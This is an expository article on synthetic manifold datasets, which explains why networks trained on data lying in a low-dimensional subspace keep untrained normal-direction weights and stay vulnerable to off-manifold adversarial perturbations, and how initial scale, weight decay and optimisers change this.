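# Synthetic datasets with known low-dimensional structure for studying how networks respond off the data manifold

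## Tangent and normal directions, and why researchers build the data themselves

A neural network that classifies images takes one number per pixel and returns a score for each class. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores match the labels on a set of examples. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and nearly all points in that space look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, recognisable images lie on or near a smooth surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold.

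Nobody has an equation for the surface, or manifold, on which photographs lie. Such an equation would help researchers study adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to alter a network's answer although the correct answer stays the same. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) traces them to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network's answer changes. The boundary can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still leave many nearby points on the wrong side. Testing this claim requires knowing which directions lead off the manifold. Researchers therefore often generate data from a formula, which gives them the exact surface and all the directions along it or away from it.

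### A circle in three dimensions

On a circle of radius 1 that lies flat in three-dimensional space, one number, the angle θ, determines each point through the rule g(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, 0). The angle is the latent factor and the rule g is the generator. The ambient dimension d, the number of input coordinates, is 3. The intrinsic dimension k, the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on the circle, is 1. The codimension, d − k, is 2.

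At each point there is one tangent direction, along the circle. The two independent normal directions, perpendicular to the circle, are the radial direction, which lies in the circle's plane, and the vertical. These two differ in a way that matters for training. The linear span of the data, the smallest linear subspace that contains every data point, is the horizontal plane. Other points on the circle vary along the radial direction because it lies in that plane, but no data point has a vertical component.

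Khoury and Hadfield-Menell emphasize codimension. A classifier that withstands every perturbation up to size ε must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube has dimension d no matter how small k is.

### The exact split

A generator turns k latent factors z into an input x = g(z). Its Jacobian J_g is a d × k matrix of derivatives, and each column shows how x moves when one latent factor changes. These columns span the tangent space, the set of all tangent directions at x, as *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* (2024) explains for generative models.

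The columns of J_g are usually neither perpendicular nor of unit length. A QR decomposition factors J_g into QR, where Q has k perpendicular unit columns with the same span. The matrix P_T = QQᵀ then projects any vector onto the tangent space, and I − P_T projects it onto the normal space. A singular value decomposition gives the same projector and also shows where the generator supplies fewer than k tangent directions, because a singular value is zero at those points.

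The network has a Jacobian of its own, J, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For a single output this is the input gradient. It splits as

J = J P_T + J (I − P_T).

The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of J. The normal sensitivity is the size of J(I − P_T).

For example, the unit tangent to the circle at the point (0.6, 0.8, 0) is (−0.8, 0.6, 0). If the function f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ stands in for a network, its gradient is (2, 1, 3). The tangent part of the gradient is (0.8, −0.6, 0), with length 1. The normal part is (1.2, 1.6, 3), with length √13, about 3.6, and it combines a slope of 2 along the radius with a slope of 3 along the vertical. The squared lengths of the two parts, 1 and 13, add up to 14, the squared length of the gradient.

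### What the labels leave open

On the circle, x₃ is always zero, so f takes the same values there as 2x₁ + x₂, whose vertical slope is zero, and 2x₁ + x₂ + 1000x₃, whose vertical slope is 1000. It also matches (2x₁ + x₂)/√(x₁² + x₂²) on the circle, where that function's normal derivatives are all zero. No number of labelled points from the circle can distinguish these four functions.

By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the latent factors is the product J J_g. Every column of J_g is tangent to the manifold, so the normal part of J does not affect the product. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) uses a product of this form to measure sensitivity along a chosen family of inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result for curved manifolds, that a smooth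 function on the manifold can be extended to the whole input space with freely chosen normal derivatives.

Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants with weight 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is then zero for every applicant, so adding a thousand times that quantity to the score changes no decision. But the gradient, which an auditor might read as an explanation of the decisions, changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), where the gender component is tiny compared with the other two.

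Such functions exist, but ordinary training may not produce them. The initial weights, the architecture, the optimiser and any regularisation (such as a penalty on large weights) determine which of the functions that fit the data the network learns. In the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, labels from the circle force w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1 because the circle spans the plane. This also fixes the radial slope, so only w₃ stays free. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) shows that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, leaves such a weight at its initial value. In a more flexible model, the labels do not fix the radial slope either.

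*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the activations inside a network. It describes the response to perturbations perpendicular to the manifold as "essentially undefined" and driven by the random structure at initialisation. That is a fair description of the vertical direction of the circle, but the linear model shows that it goes too far for the radius. The supporting experiment does not settle this because it defines the manifold by principal components, the straight directions of greatest variance, which approximate a linear span rather than a tangent space.

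Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, found a compatible result by studying changes to the weights. In many directions, a small change to the initial weights remains almost unaltered after training. These changes had virtually no effect on outputs for inputs like the training data, but they did affect outputs for inputs far from it. Those inputs are much further away than a small normal step, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't measure normal sensitivity.

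### Four measures and their baselines

In high dimensions, even a direction unrelated to the data is almost entirely normal. The space can be described by d perpendicular unit vectors, k of them tangent and d − k normal. By symmetry, each vector receives the same expected share of a random direction's squared length, 1/d, so the expected normal share is (d − k)/d. This is two thirds for the circle and 0.99 for the artificial handwritten digits in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), where k = 10 and d = 1,024.

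| Measure | f at (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Random baseline, circle | Random baseline, k = 10, d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal gradient norm, as a multiple of the full norm | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.995 |
| Normal share of the squared gradient | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.990 |
| Distance to boundary, tangent search, as a multiple of the unrestricted distance | 3.7 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Distance to boundary, normal search, as a multiple of the unrestricted distance | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.005 |
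| Angle between gradient and normal space | 15° | 35° | 5.7° |

The **normal gradient norm** is the length of (I − P_T)∇f, where ∇f is the input gradient. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, use it as a first sign of fragility but warn that a large gradient does not guarantee a nearby change of label. The norm also depends on the scale of the network's output, so multiplying the output by ten makes the norm ten times larger without changing any decision.

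The normal share is the squared normal norm divided by the squared full norm, which removes the scale. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that, in the limit of small random noise, this share equals the mean squared change in output from the normal component of the noise divided by the mean squared change from all of the noise. The equality holds only in this limit, because on a curved manifold a larger normal step can land near another part of the data.

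Bordt and colleagues instead report the tangent part as an unsquared fraction of the gradient's length, so their baseline is √(k/d), about 0.1 for the digits. If a gradient scores 0.3 on that scale, its squared tangent part is nine times what chance would give, even though its normal share of 0.91 would suggest that the network ignores the manifold. On all six of their datasets, the average gradient had a larger tangent fraction than a random vector. When they enlarged the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which leaves k at 10 and lowers the baseline to 0.012, the measured fractions fell too. Scores from datasets with different ambient dimensions therefore can't be compared without their baselines.

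In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) define the distance to the decision boundary within a given subspace as the size of the smallest perturbation in that subspace that changes the label. They show that for a random subspace of dimension m in a d-dimensional input space, and a boundary that is flat or nearly so, this distance is about √(d/m) times the unrestricted one. A search confined to the ten tangent directions of the digits should thus need steps ten times as long by chance alone, so a tenfold difference is not evidence that a network is especially robust along the data manifold. The formula is loose when m is small, so for a low-dimensional manifold it is safer to compare with a batch of random subspaces of the same dimension.

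On a curved manifold, a tangent perturbation is an on-manifold perturbation, meaning one that ends at a point of the manifold, only while the step is very small. In the circle example, let the boundary be the set where f = 0. From (0.6, 0.8, 0), the straight tangent line meets the boundary after a distance of 2.0, but the path along the circle meets it after 1.1.

Searching the tangent and normal directions separately can still miss adversarial examples. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the data lie on a line segment in the plane and all have the same label. The decision boundary is far from the segment on both sides except at many narrow slots, where it comes within ε/2. Perturbations along the segment never change the classifier's prediction. Perpendicular steps of size ε change it only at the slots, whose total length shrinks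 towards zero as their number grows. The gaps between slots also shrink, so with enough slots, a slanted step of size ε can reach one from any point on the segment. The adversarial risk is then close to zero for tangent or normal perturbations alone, but it is one when perturbations in any direction are allowed.

The cosine of a vector's angle to the normal space is the square root of its normal share, so for a gradient the angle adds no information. It is more useful for describing the direction of an adversarial perturbation found by a search procedure. In the digit space, a random vector already lies within about six degrees of the normal space, so a small angle means little unless it is clearly below six degrees.

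### Normal directions with and without a label

Add a second circle to the example, of radius 2, in the same plane and with a different label. The radius at a point of the inner circle now leads to data of the other class: it is a label-carrying normal direction. The vertical still leads to no data of any class and is a label-free normal direction. (Concentric spheres are the same arrangement in more dimensions.)

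The network has to be sensitive along the radius. Any function that outputs −1 on the inner circle and +1 on the outer one must have an average slope of 2 across the unit gap between them. The slope may still be zero at the two circles and steep in between, in which case gradients taken at data points would miss the sensitivity, but measuring the distance to the decision boundary would detect it.

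Changing the classification along the vertical direction serves no purpose. Melamed and colleagues call such a change especially undesirable in their setting, because the perturbation moves the input further from every example of either class. The obvious alternative is to keep the label of the nearest data point. For flat data, He and colleagues express this as the extension that stays constant in all perpendicular directions. This choice is a convention, because the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one given the true distribution of the data, is undefined off the manifold, where, as Srinivas and colleagues note, no class has any probability. The convention is easy to defend for small steps, and in the two-circle example the data point directly below is the nearest one at any height.

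A single number for normal sensitivity combines the useful radial slope with the useless vertical one. If the two circles lie in 1,024 dimensions, each point has one normal direction that carries information about the label and 1,022 that don't.

Whether movement along a manifold changes the label depends on how the labels are laid out. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's framework, each class has its own manifold, so movement along a manifold keeps the label. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) predicts that small movements along the manifold of natural data also keep the label. When both labels share one manifold, such as a single circle labelled by the sign of 2x₁ + x₂, movement along tangent directions can change the label, while movement in the vertical direction never does.

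### What goes wrong on natural data

All these measures need P_T, which has to be estimated for natural data. Suppose someone's estimate of the circle's tangent at (0.6, 0.8, 0) tilts ten degrees up or down from the true direction. The normal share of f, which is actually 0.93, would come out as 0.98 if the estimate tilts up and 0.84 if it tilts down. The whole difference would look like network behaviour, even though the function has not changed.

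*Geometry and Generalization* (2021) points out that nobody can identify a manifold's normal spaces without knowing the manifold. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) estimates tangents from the Jacobian of a trained encoder, a network that maps images to latent factors. It lists several sources of approximation error, so it keeps only the dominant directions, ten in its experiments.

Bordt and colleagues avoid the problem where they can. They train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them, and then use the second network to generate new digits with exact tangents. For more complex images, good generators of this type need nearly as many latent factors as there are pixels. At k = d every direction is tangent and none is normal, so they use estimated tangents for those images instead. In *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its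 target?*, Ribas and Oliveras Tous (2026) study maps of where an image-generating model is likely to err. They calibrate on synthetic manifolds, where they set their threshold for a harmful map before looking at any scores from natural images.

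## Data on a linear subspace: the weights perpendicular to the data are never trained

A linear subspace is the simplest data manifold. Its tangent directions are the same at every point and span the subspace, so no data point has a component along a normal direction. All normal directions are therefore label-free. A network trained on such data generally still responds to changes along them, and the formula for a single training step shows why.

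### A linear model in two dimensions

Suppose the training set consists of the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with target values 2 and −2, and the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss, the number that measures how badly the model fits. If the loss is half the mean squared error, its gradient with respect to w = (w₁, w₂) is the average over the training points of

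(f(x) − y) x,

where y is the target. This is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Both inputs have a second coordinate of zero, so the gradient does too, however large the errors are.

With a step size of 0.5 and random initial weights (0.3, −0.7), w₁ moves to 1.15, 1.575, and 1.79, approaching 2, while w₂ stays at −0.7. The trained model fits both points perfectly, and its slope in the vertical direction is −0.7, a value that no data point influenced.

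The same result holds for a tilted line. If the unit vector e points along the line, every input is a multiple of e, so every update to w is too, and the component of w perpendicular to e keeps its initial value.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derive how the weights of a linear model change during training. With noise-free labels, the gap between the weight along a principal direction of the inputs and its correct value shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt/τ), where t is the training time, τ depends on the learning rate, and λ measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. If λ is small but positive, the gap shrinks slowly. If λ is zero, the gap never shrinks, and Advani and Saxe call these directions a "frozen subspace".

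### The same argument for a ReLU network

A two-layer ReLU network with m neurons computes

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x),

and the sign of N(x) is its answer. Neuron i is active when wᵢ · x is positive, and uᵢ is its output weight. The derivative of N with respect to wᵢ is uᵢx if the neuron is active and zero otherwise. The loss gradient for wᵢ is therefore again a weighted sum of training inputs. The coefficients are more complicated than in the linear model and change at every step, but a sum of vectors in a subspace stays in the subspace. If nᵢ is the part of wᵢ normal to the data, gradient descent never changes nᵢ. The same holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of the data at each step.

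The normal parts do not affect training either, because wᵢ · x does not involve nᵢ when x lies in the subspace. A network that started with different normal parts would train in exactly the same way and end with the same tangent weights. So the normal parts are statistically independent of everything the network learns, and the proofs below depend on this.

For a small example, take training data on the horizontal axis of a plane, with label +1 on the right and −1 on the left. Suppose training has produced these four neurons:

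| Neuron | Output weight | Horizontal weight after training | Vertical weight, still at its initial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −3 | 0.5 |

At (1, 0), neurons 1 and 3 are active. The output is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, which has the right sign, and the vertical slope is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. At (−1, 0), neurons 2 and 4 are active, the output is −1 and the vertical slope is −0.35. In general, the normal part of the input gradient is the sum of uᵢnᵢ over the active neurons. Training affects this sum only indirectly, by changing the tangent weights, which determine which neurons are active.

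He et al. demonstrate the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with a fully connected first layer to 98.14% test accuracy and found the direction in pixel space in which the images vary least. Changing the first-layer weights along this direction did not change the network's output for an image. The original and altered networks gave different outputs only when the image was also moved in that direction.

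### How large the normal gradient is

Melamed and colleagues derive a bound from this observation. Their network has the two-layer form above, without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input). Each initial first-layer weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, a standard choice. Each output weight is randomly set to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed, so only the first layer trains. The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is logistic. The data can be any number of points, arranged in any way within a k-dimensional subspace.

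Let x₀ be any point of the subspace, whether or not it was in the training set, and let a be the number of neurons active there. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−(d−k)/16) over the initial weights, the normal gradient norm at x₀ is at least

√( a(d − k) / (2md) ).

The normal gradient is a sum of a independent random vectors, each with d − k coordinates of variance 1/(md), so its expected squared length is a(d − k)/(md). In high dimensions the squared length stays close to this expectation. The probability that it falls below half the expectation is at most e^(−(d−k)/16), and a matching argument shows that it is also unlikely to exceed twice the expectation.

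An MNIST image has d = 784 pixels. If the data fill a subspace of dimension 28, the codimension is 756. With half the neurons active, the lower bound is 0.49, the typical value is 0.69 and the upper bound is 0.98. The chance that the lower bound fails is about 3 in 10²¹.

The formula depends only on the fraction of active neurons and the fraction of directions that are normal, so widening the network does not make it steeper. Codimension has a modest effect once most directions are normal. If the data filled half of the 784 dimensions instead of 28, the typical gradient would fall from 0.69 to 0.50.

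The same calculation gives the normal gradient before training, when about half the neurons are active at any given input. The sensitivity is therefore already present at the start, and training fails to remove it. Before training, the expected normal share of the squared gradient is close to the random baseline (d − k)/d, which is 0.96 here. If fitting the labels makes the tangent part grow, the share drops below the baseline even though the normal part doesn't shrink. This is consistent with what Bordt and colleagues found, that trained networks' gradients have a larger tangent fraction than random vectors. A network can therefore look well aligned with the data on the relative measure and still be steep in the normal directions.

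### From a large gradient to a changed answer

A gradient describes only a very small step. In the four-neuron example, moving down from (1, 0) by a distance t gives the output 1 − 0.7t, which reaches zero at t = 1.43, so the gradient correctly predicts the change of answer. From (−1, 0), the gradient also predicts that moving down will change the answer, at t = 2.86. But neuron 3, which was inactive at the start, switches on at t = 1.25. Its output weight is negative, so the output peaks there at about −0.56 and then falls, and no downward step changes the answer.

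Theorem 5.1 of Melamed and colleagues gets round this difficulty by choosing another direction. It uses the normal parts of all m neurons, active or not:

v = (sum of nᵢ over neurons with uᵢ < 0) − (sum of nᵢ over neurons with uᵢ > 0).

To change a positive answer one steps along v, and to change a negative answer one steps along −v.

Suppose the network's answer is positive. A step along v changes the input to neuron i in proportion to v · nᵢ. This product contains the neuron's own term, ‖nᵢ‖², which is about (d − k)/d and enters with the opposite sign to uᵢ. It also contains the overlaps of nᵢ with the other m − 1 normal parts, which have random signs and add up to about √(m(d − k))/d. If the codimension is well above the width, the neuron's own term is larger than the summed overlaps for all the neurons at once. The step then raises the input to every neuron that lowers the output and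 lowers the input to every neuron that raises it, so no neuron can switch on and push the output back.

The gradient direction lacks this guarantee. It includes terms only from neurons active at x₀, so an inactive neuron contributes nothing to it, and whether that neuron switches on depends only on its overlaps with the active neurons.

The theorem states that a step along v or −v changes the sign of the output and that its length is at most

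8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/a′) · √(d/(d − k)),

where a′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to N(x₀). Only these neurons are certain to help, which is why their number appears in the bound. A confidently classified input needs a longer step because the step has to undo its whole output. The last factor shrinks as codimension grows, but it is already 1.41 when half the directions are normal and can never go below 1.

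Since v depends on the weights and not on x₀, the same direction works for every input in the subspace, and only the sign and length of the step need adjusting. When half the neurons are active, v makes an angle of about 45° with the line of the input's own normal gradient, so the initial slope along v is only about 1.4 times smaller than along that gradient.

To show that such steps are short relative to the inputs, Melamed and colleagues use the fact that the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow. If the number of training steps is at most polynomial in d, the least confidently classified training points end up with outputs of order log²d at most. An input with coordinates of size around 1 has length around √d, which is much larger when d is large. At d = 784, however, log²d is 44 and √d is 28, so this comparison describes the limit of high dimension and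 is not an estimate for small images.

The theorem also requires the codimension to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With d = 784 and codimension 756, the width m can be at most 3. For a network of that width with one active neuron on the opposing side, the guaranteed step is about 35 times the output, with probability at least 0.82. For an output of 1, that step would be longer than the input itself. The theorem establishes how the step scales, but it does not cover networks of ordinary width at this input size.

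Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their proof technique. In one experiment, they placed seven data points on a line in the plane, which leaves a single normal direction, far fewer than the condition requires. They trained all layers from the default initial weights, and a rather small step off the line still crossed the decision boundary. The four-neuron example shows what can fail when there are so few normal directions. There v points down, which should lower the output of any positively classified input, but on the left half of the axis a short downward step raises the output. When the data has few normal directions, a network can be fragile at many points even if no single direction moves them all across the decision boundary.

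### Training to convergence

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) objects that the frozen weights matter only because training stops early. If a ReLU network separates its training data and training with the logistic loss continues indefinitely, the weights grow without limit. Their direction approaches that of a solution to the maximum-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training point an output of the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. In such a solution every wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so its normal part is zero.

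The normal parts of the weights never change while the tangent parts grow, so the normal parts' share of the total weight tends to zero. The step needed to change an answer also grows, because the bound in Theorem 5.1 is proportional to the output, and the outputs grow. But the loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the outputs rise, so this growth is extremely slow, and Haldar and colleagues accept that the initial weights still have an effect in any finite training run.

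They propose a mechanism that persists after training converges. In their model, the data form C clusters, each with one label. Each cluster lies, up to some noise, on its own flat k-dimensional patch. The patches are parallel, and each has a random offset with variance τ² in each of the d coordinates.

The offsets let training change weights that would otherwise stay frozen. In the two-dimensional linear model, if the data lay on the line x₂ = 1 instead of x₂ = 0, the gradient for w₂ would equal the average error, and training would use w₂ as a bias term. Haldar and colleagues call the corresponding parts of the first-layer weights "volatile biases". They carry no information about where a point lies within its cluster, but an attacker can exploit them by moving the point off the patch.

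Their Theorem 4.2 covers a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained to convergence. It bounds the size of a tangent step and of a normal step that each change the answer with high probability. Up to constant factors, with b as the smaller class's share of the clusters, the bounds are:

| | Euclidean length | Largest change to any coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal step | k / (b√(C(d − k)τ²)) | k√(2 log 2(d − k)) / (b(d − k)τ) |
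| Tangent step | √k / (b√(C(2 + τ²))) | (√k + τ√(2 log 2k)) / (b(2 + τ²)) |

The assumptions keep τ² at or below the order of k/d. At that largest value, the Euclidean length of the normal step settles at the order of √k/(b√C) as d grows, the same order as the tangent step. The normal step is longer when τ² is smaller. The Euclidean bounds therefore do not show that an attack needs a shorter step in the normal direction than in the tangent direction.

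The two steps differ in the largest change they make to any coordinate. This change tends to zero for the normal step, while its bound for the tangent step stays constant. Part of this is geometry, because a step of fixed length spread evenly over more coordinates changes each one less. In a simulation with a randomly oriented subspace, the largest coordinate change from the tangent steps also fell towards zero. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the random orientation, so the contrast depends on how the subspace lies relative to the coordinate axes. The theorem also assumes that kτ² exceeds a constant. Combined with the limit on τ², this means d can grow no faster than k², so the theorem as stated does not cover ever larger inputs with a fixed intrinsic dimension.

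The two theorems also concern different kinds of normal direction. In the theorem of Haldar and colleagues, the normal step runs along the label-weighted sum of the cluster offsets, so it moves a point away from its own class's offsets and towards those of the other class. This direction therefore carries information about the label, while the directions in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues do not. For directions in which no data lie at all, the convergence argument predicts that the network's reaction fades relative to its output, given unlimited training.

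Haldar and colleagues simulated 1,000 data points with intrinsic dimension 100 and measured the attack strength at which accuracy fell to 10%. As the ambient dimension grew, this strength, measured in Euclidean distance, followed the same trends as the bounds. With the ambient dimension fixed at 2,000, networks became more robust as the intrinsic dimension rose. Smaller initial weights and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved robustness only slightly, which fits a mechanism based on trained weights. At higher ambient dimension, a smaller proportion of each unrestricted attack lay along the data subspace, but the same is true of a random direction.

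Adding a grey border to MNIST digits increases the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension. A border three pixels wide takes each image from 784 to 1,156 pixels without changing the distances between images. In experiments with a convolutional network, smaller Euclidean perturbations were enough to fool the network as the border widened, until the effect levelled off. Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size, showed the same pattern under attacks that limit the change per pixel.

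They also trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. The ambient dimension rises from 12,288 at 64 × 64 pixels to 307,200 at 320 × 320. One estimate of intrinsic dimension stayed at 12, and two others rose only slightly, from about 21 to 23 and from 29 to 31. The networks were more vulnerable to adversarial attack at higher resolution. However, the attack limited the change to each pixel, and the same limit allows a Euclidean step five times as long at the highest resolution as at the lowest, which alone would raise vulnerability.

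Frozen weights are an unlikely cause of these image results, because a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. The digit in the middle therefore trains the same weights that are applied to the border. The experiments link vulnerability to extra input dimensions but don't identify the mechanism. Haldar and colleagues nevertheless call the dimension gap the root cause of attacks that leave the manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects to dimension-gap explanations of adversarial examples in general, because such examples also exist on the manifold, where the gap plays no part.

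### Deeper networks and curved data

He and colleagues prove that the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the data keeps its initial value in fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, with all layers trained. As in the two-layer case, this is because the loss gradient for a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of training inputs.

The gradient estimate also partly carries over. Let δᵢ be the derivative of the output with respect to the input of first-layer neuron i. At a point of the subspace, the normal gradient is the sum of δᵢnᵢ. The δᵢ depend only on what the network learned, so they are independent of the nᵢ, and the normal gradient's typical length is ‖δ‖√((d − k)/d). In the two-layer network with fixed output weights, ‖δ‖ is √(a/m), which gives the earlier formula. In a deeper network, or with a trained output layer, ‖δ‖ depends on training, so guaranteeing a large normal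 gradient would require a lower bound on ‖δ‖. The theorems of He and colleagues bound the normal response only from above, so they allow a large response but don't prove that one occurs.

The untrained part of the weights can come from earlier training instead of random initialization. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) studies deep linear networks (networks without ReLU or any other nonlinearity) that learn one task and then train on another. Training on the second task doesn't change the part of the first layer perpendicular to the new data, so the network's response in those directions still reflects the old data.

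In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) relax the idealisation that data are exactly flat by giving the normal directions a small variance. Their example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but the smallest birds overlap with the largest insects. The presence of a beak, which contributes little variance, would separate the rest. Gradient descent has to keep its steps small enough for the high-variance feature, so it learns the low-variance one slowly. For logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network with both layers trained, they prove that learning in the low-variance directions gets slower as the variance there shrinks relative to the rest. In their figure of a neural network trained on such data, accuracy was 100% after 100 passes through the data, but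 the boundary kept moving to a safer position long afterwards. The proof concerns linear networks and a direction that carries the label, so it does not cover label-free directions in ReLU networks.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies convolutional networks, which the earlier theorems leave out. Its networks have random, untrained weights, so it cannot show what training on low-dimensional data does to them.

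In Open Problem 7.1, Melamed and colleagues consider curved data and ask under what conditions on the manifold, the data distribution and the network a point has a small adversarial perturbation orthogonal to the tangent space there. As of October 2026, no general answer appears to have been published.

Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 require only that the data lie in a linear subspace, not that they fill it evenly, so they also apply to any curved manifold whose linear span is smaller than the input space, with the dimension of the span replacing k. For a circle in 1,024 dimensions, the weights along 1,022 normal directions are frozen. The weights along the radial direction, which is also normal to the circle, are not frozen, because that direction lies inside the span. The unsolved part of the problem concerns normal directions of this kind. If a curved manifold spans the whole input space, all its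 normal directions lie inside the span, and an explanation of its normal sensitivity must come from what training does to the weights.

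## How initial scale, weight decay, optimiser, depth and noise change the normal response

When the training data lie in a subspace, gradient descent leaves the components of the first-layer weights normal to that subspace at their initial values, so their initial scale should determine how strongly the trained network responds off the subspace. The response should also change with anything that alters these components independently of the data or amplifies their effect in later layers.

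### Smaller initial weights

Melamed and colleagues repeat their gradient estimate for initial first-layer weights with any standard deviation β, where the standard choice is 1/√d. Their Theorem 6.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−(d−k)/16), the normal gradient norm at a point of the subspace is at most

β √( 2a(d − k) / m ),

where m is the number of neurons and a the number active at that point. The lower bound from Theorem 4.1 also scales with β and is half as large, so together they fix the gradient to within a factor of two.

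If β = 1/(d√2), the upper bound is at most 1/√d. For MNIST images, with d = 784, this choice makes the initial weights 40 times smaller than usual. The normal gradient is then at most 0.036, compared with a typical 0.69 at the usual scale. Judging by the gradient alone, a normal step that cancels an output of 1 would have to be at least 28 long, about the length of an input whose coordinates have size 1.

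A normal displacement z changes the input of neuron i by nᵢ · z, where nᵢ is the normal part of its weights. If the tangent weights stay the same, halving every nᵢ therefore has the same effect as halving z, whatever the size of z, so every normal distance to the decision boundary doubles. In the four-neuron example of the previous section, halving the vertical weights moves the boundary below (1, 0) from a distance of 1.43 to 2.86.

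You can't shrink only the normal parts of the initial weights without knowing the subspace. Scaling down the whole first layer also shrinks the initial tangent weights, which changes how the network trains. Melamed and colleagues divided the initial first-layer weights of three-layer networks by a range of factors and trained each network. They then attacked 200 random points with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps towards a change of label. They ran the attack within the data subspace, perpendicular to it, and without restriction.

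The first dataset consisted of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions. Smaller initial weights increased the distance to the boundary for the perpendicular and unrestricted searches, but had almost no effect on the distance within the subspace. The sphere's radial direction counts as part of the subspace here. The unrestricted distance can never exceed the distance within the subspace, so it must level off once the boundary is as far away perpendicular to the subspace as within it.

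The second dataset was MNIST projected onto its first 32 principal components, which places the images exactly on a subspace. The result was the same. The images vary realistically within the subspace, but the experiment doesn't test the full digits, which need 86 components to account for 90% of their variance and 153 for 95%.

Melamed and colleagues also repeated the seven-point experiment from the previous section with a five-layer network, training all layers. With default initial weights, the decision boundary again passed close to the points. When they divided the initial weights of every layer by three, the boundary ran almost perpendicular to the line.

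### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, where λ is the decay coefficient. The penalty's gradient, λw, pulls every weight towards zero whether or not the data vary in that direction. The loss on the data has no gradient in the normal directions, so each gradient step with step size η multiplies the normal parts of the weights by 1 − ηλ. After T steps they are (1 − ηλ)^T times their initial size. In Theorem 6.2 of Melamed and colleagues, weight decay multiplies the upper bound on the normal gradient by the same factor.

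With a step size of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, weight decay removes 0.005% of the normal parts at each step. About 61% of their original size remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000. Decay takes about 74,000 steps to match the effect of starting with weights forty times smaller. A short training run with weak decay therefore leaves most of the normal response in place.

Stronger decay removes the normal response faster but worsens the fit more. In linear regression with one tangent direction of variance v, the tangent weight settles at v/(v + λ) times its correct value, while the normal weights go to zero for any positive decay coefficient λ. For v = 1/3 and λ = 0.0005, the tangent weight is 0.15% too small. Given enough steps, weak decay can therefore remove the normal response with little loss of accuracy.

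He and colleagues measured this trade-off in ReLU networks. Their inputs had three tangent and two normal coordinates, and the target was the sum of sin(πxⱼ) over the tangent coordinates. They set all the initial normal weights to 1 and trained on 5,000 examples for 100 passes, or 10,000 steps, with step sizes falling from 0.01 to 0.0001. A larger decay coefficient reduced the response to normal displacements but raised both the training and the test loss. With their penalty, λ‖w‖² without the factor of one half, this schedule shrinks the normal weights to about 36% of their initial values at λ = 0.01 and 95% at λ = 0.0005. They needed decay strong enough to harm the fit because the run was short.

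### Optimisers that rescale each coordinate

Momentum methods and the conjugate gradient method update the weights with combinations of past gradients, so like plain gradient descent they leave the normal parts of the weights unchanged. Adam, the default optimiser in much of deep learning, divides each coordinate of the update by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical gradient size, so its updates can point out of the subspace and change the normal parts.

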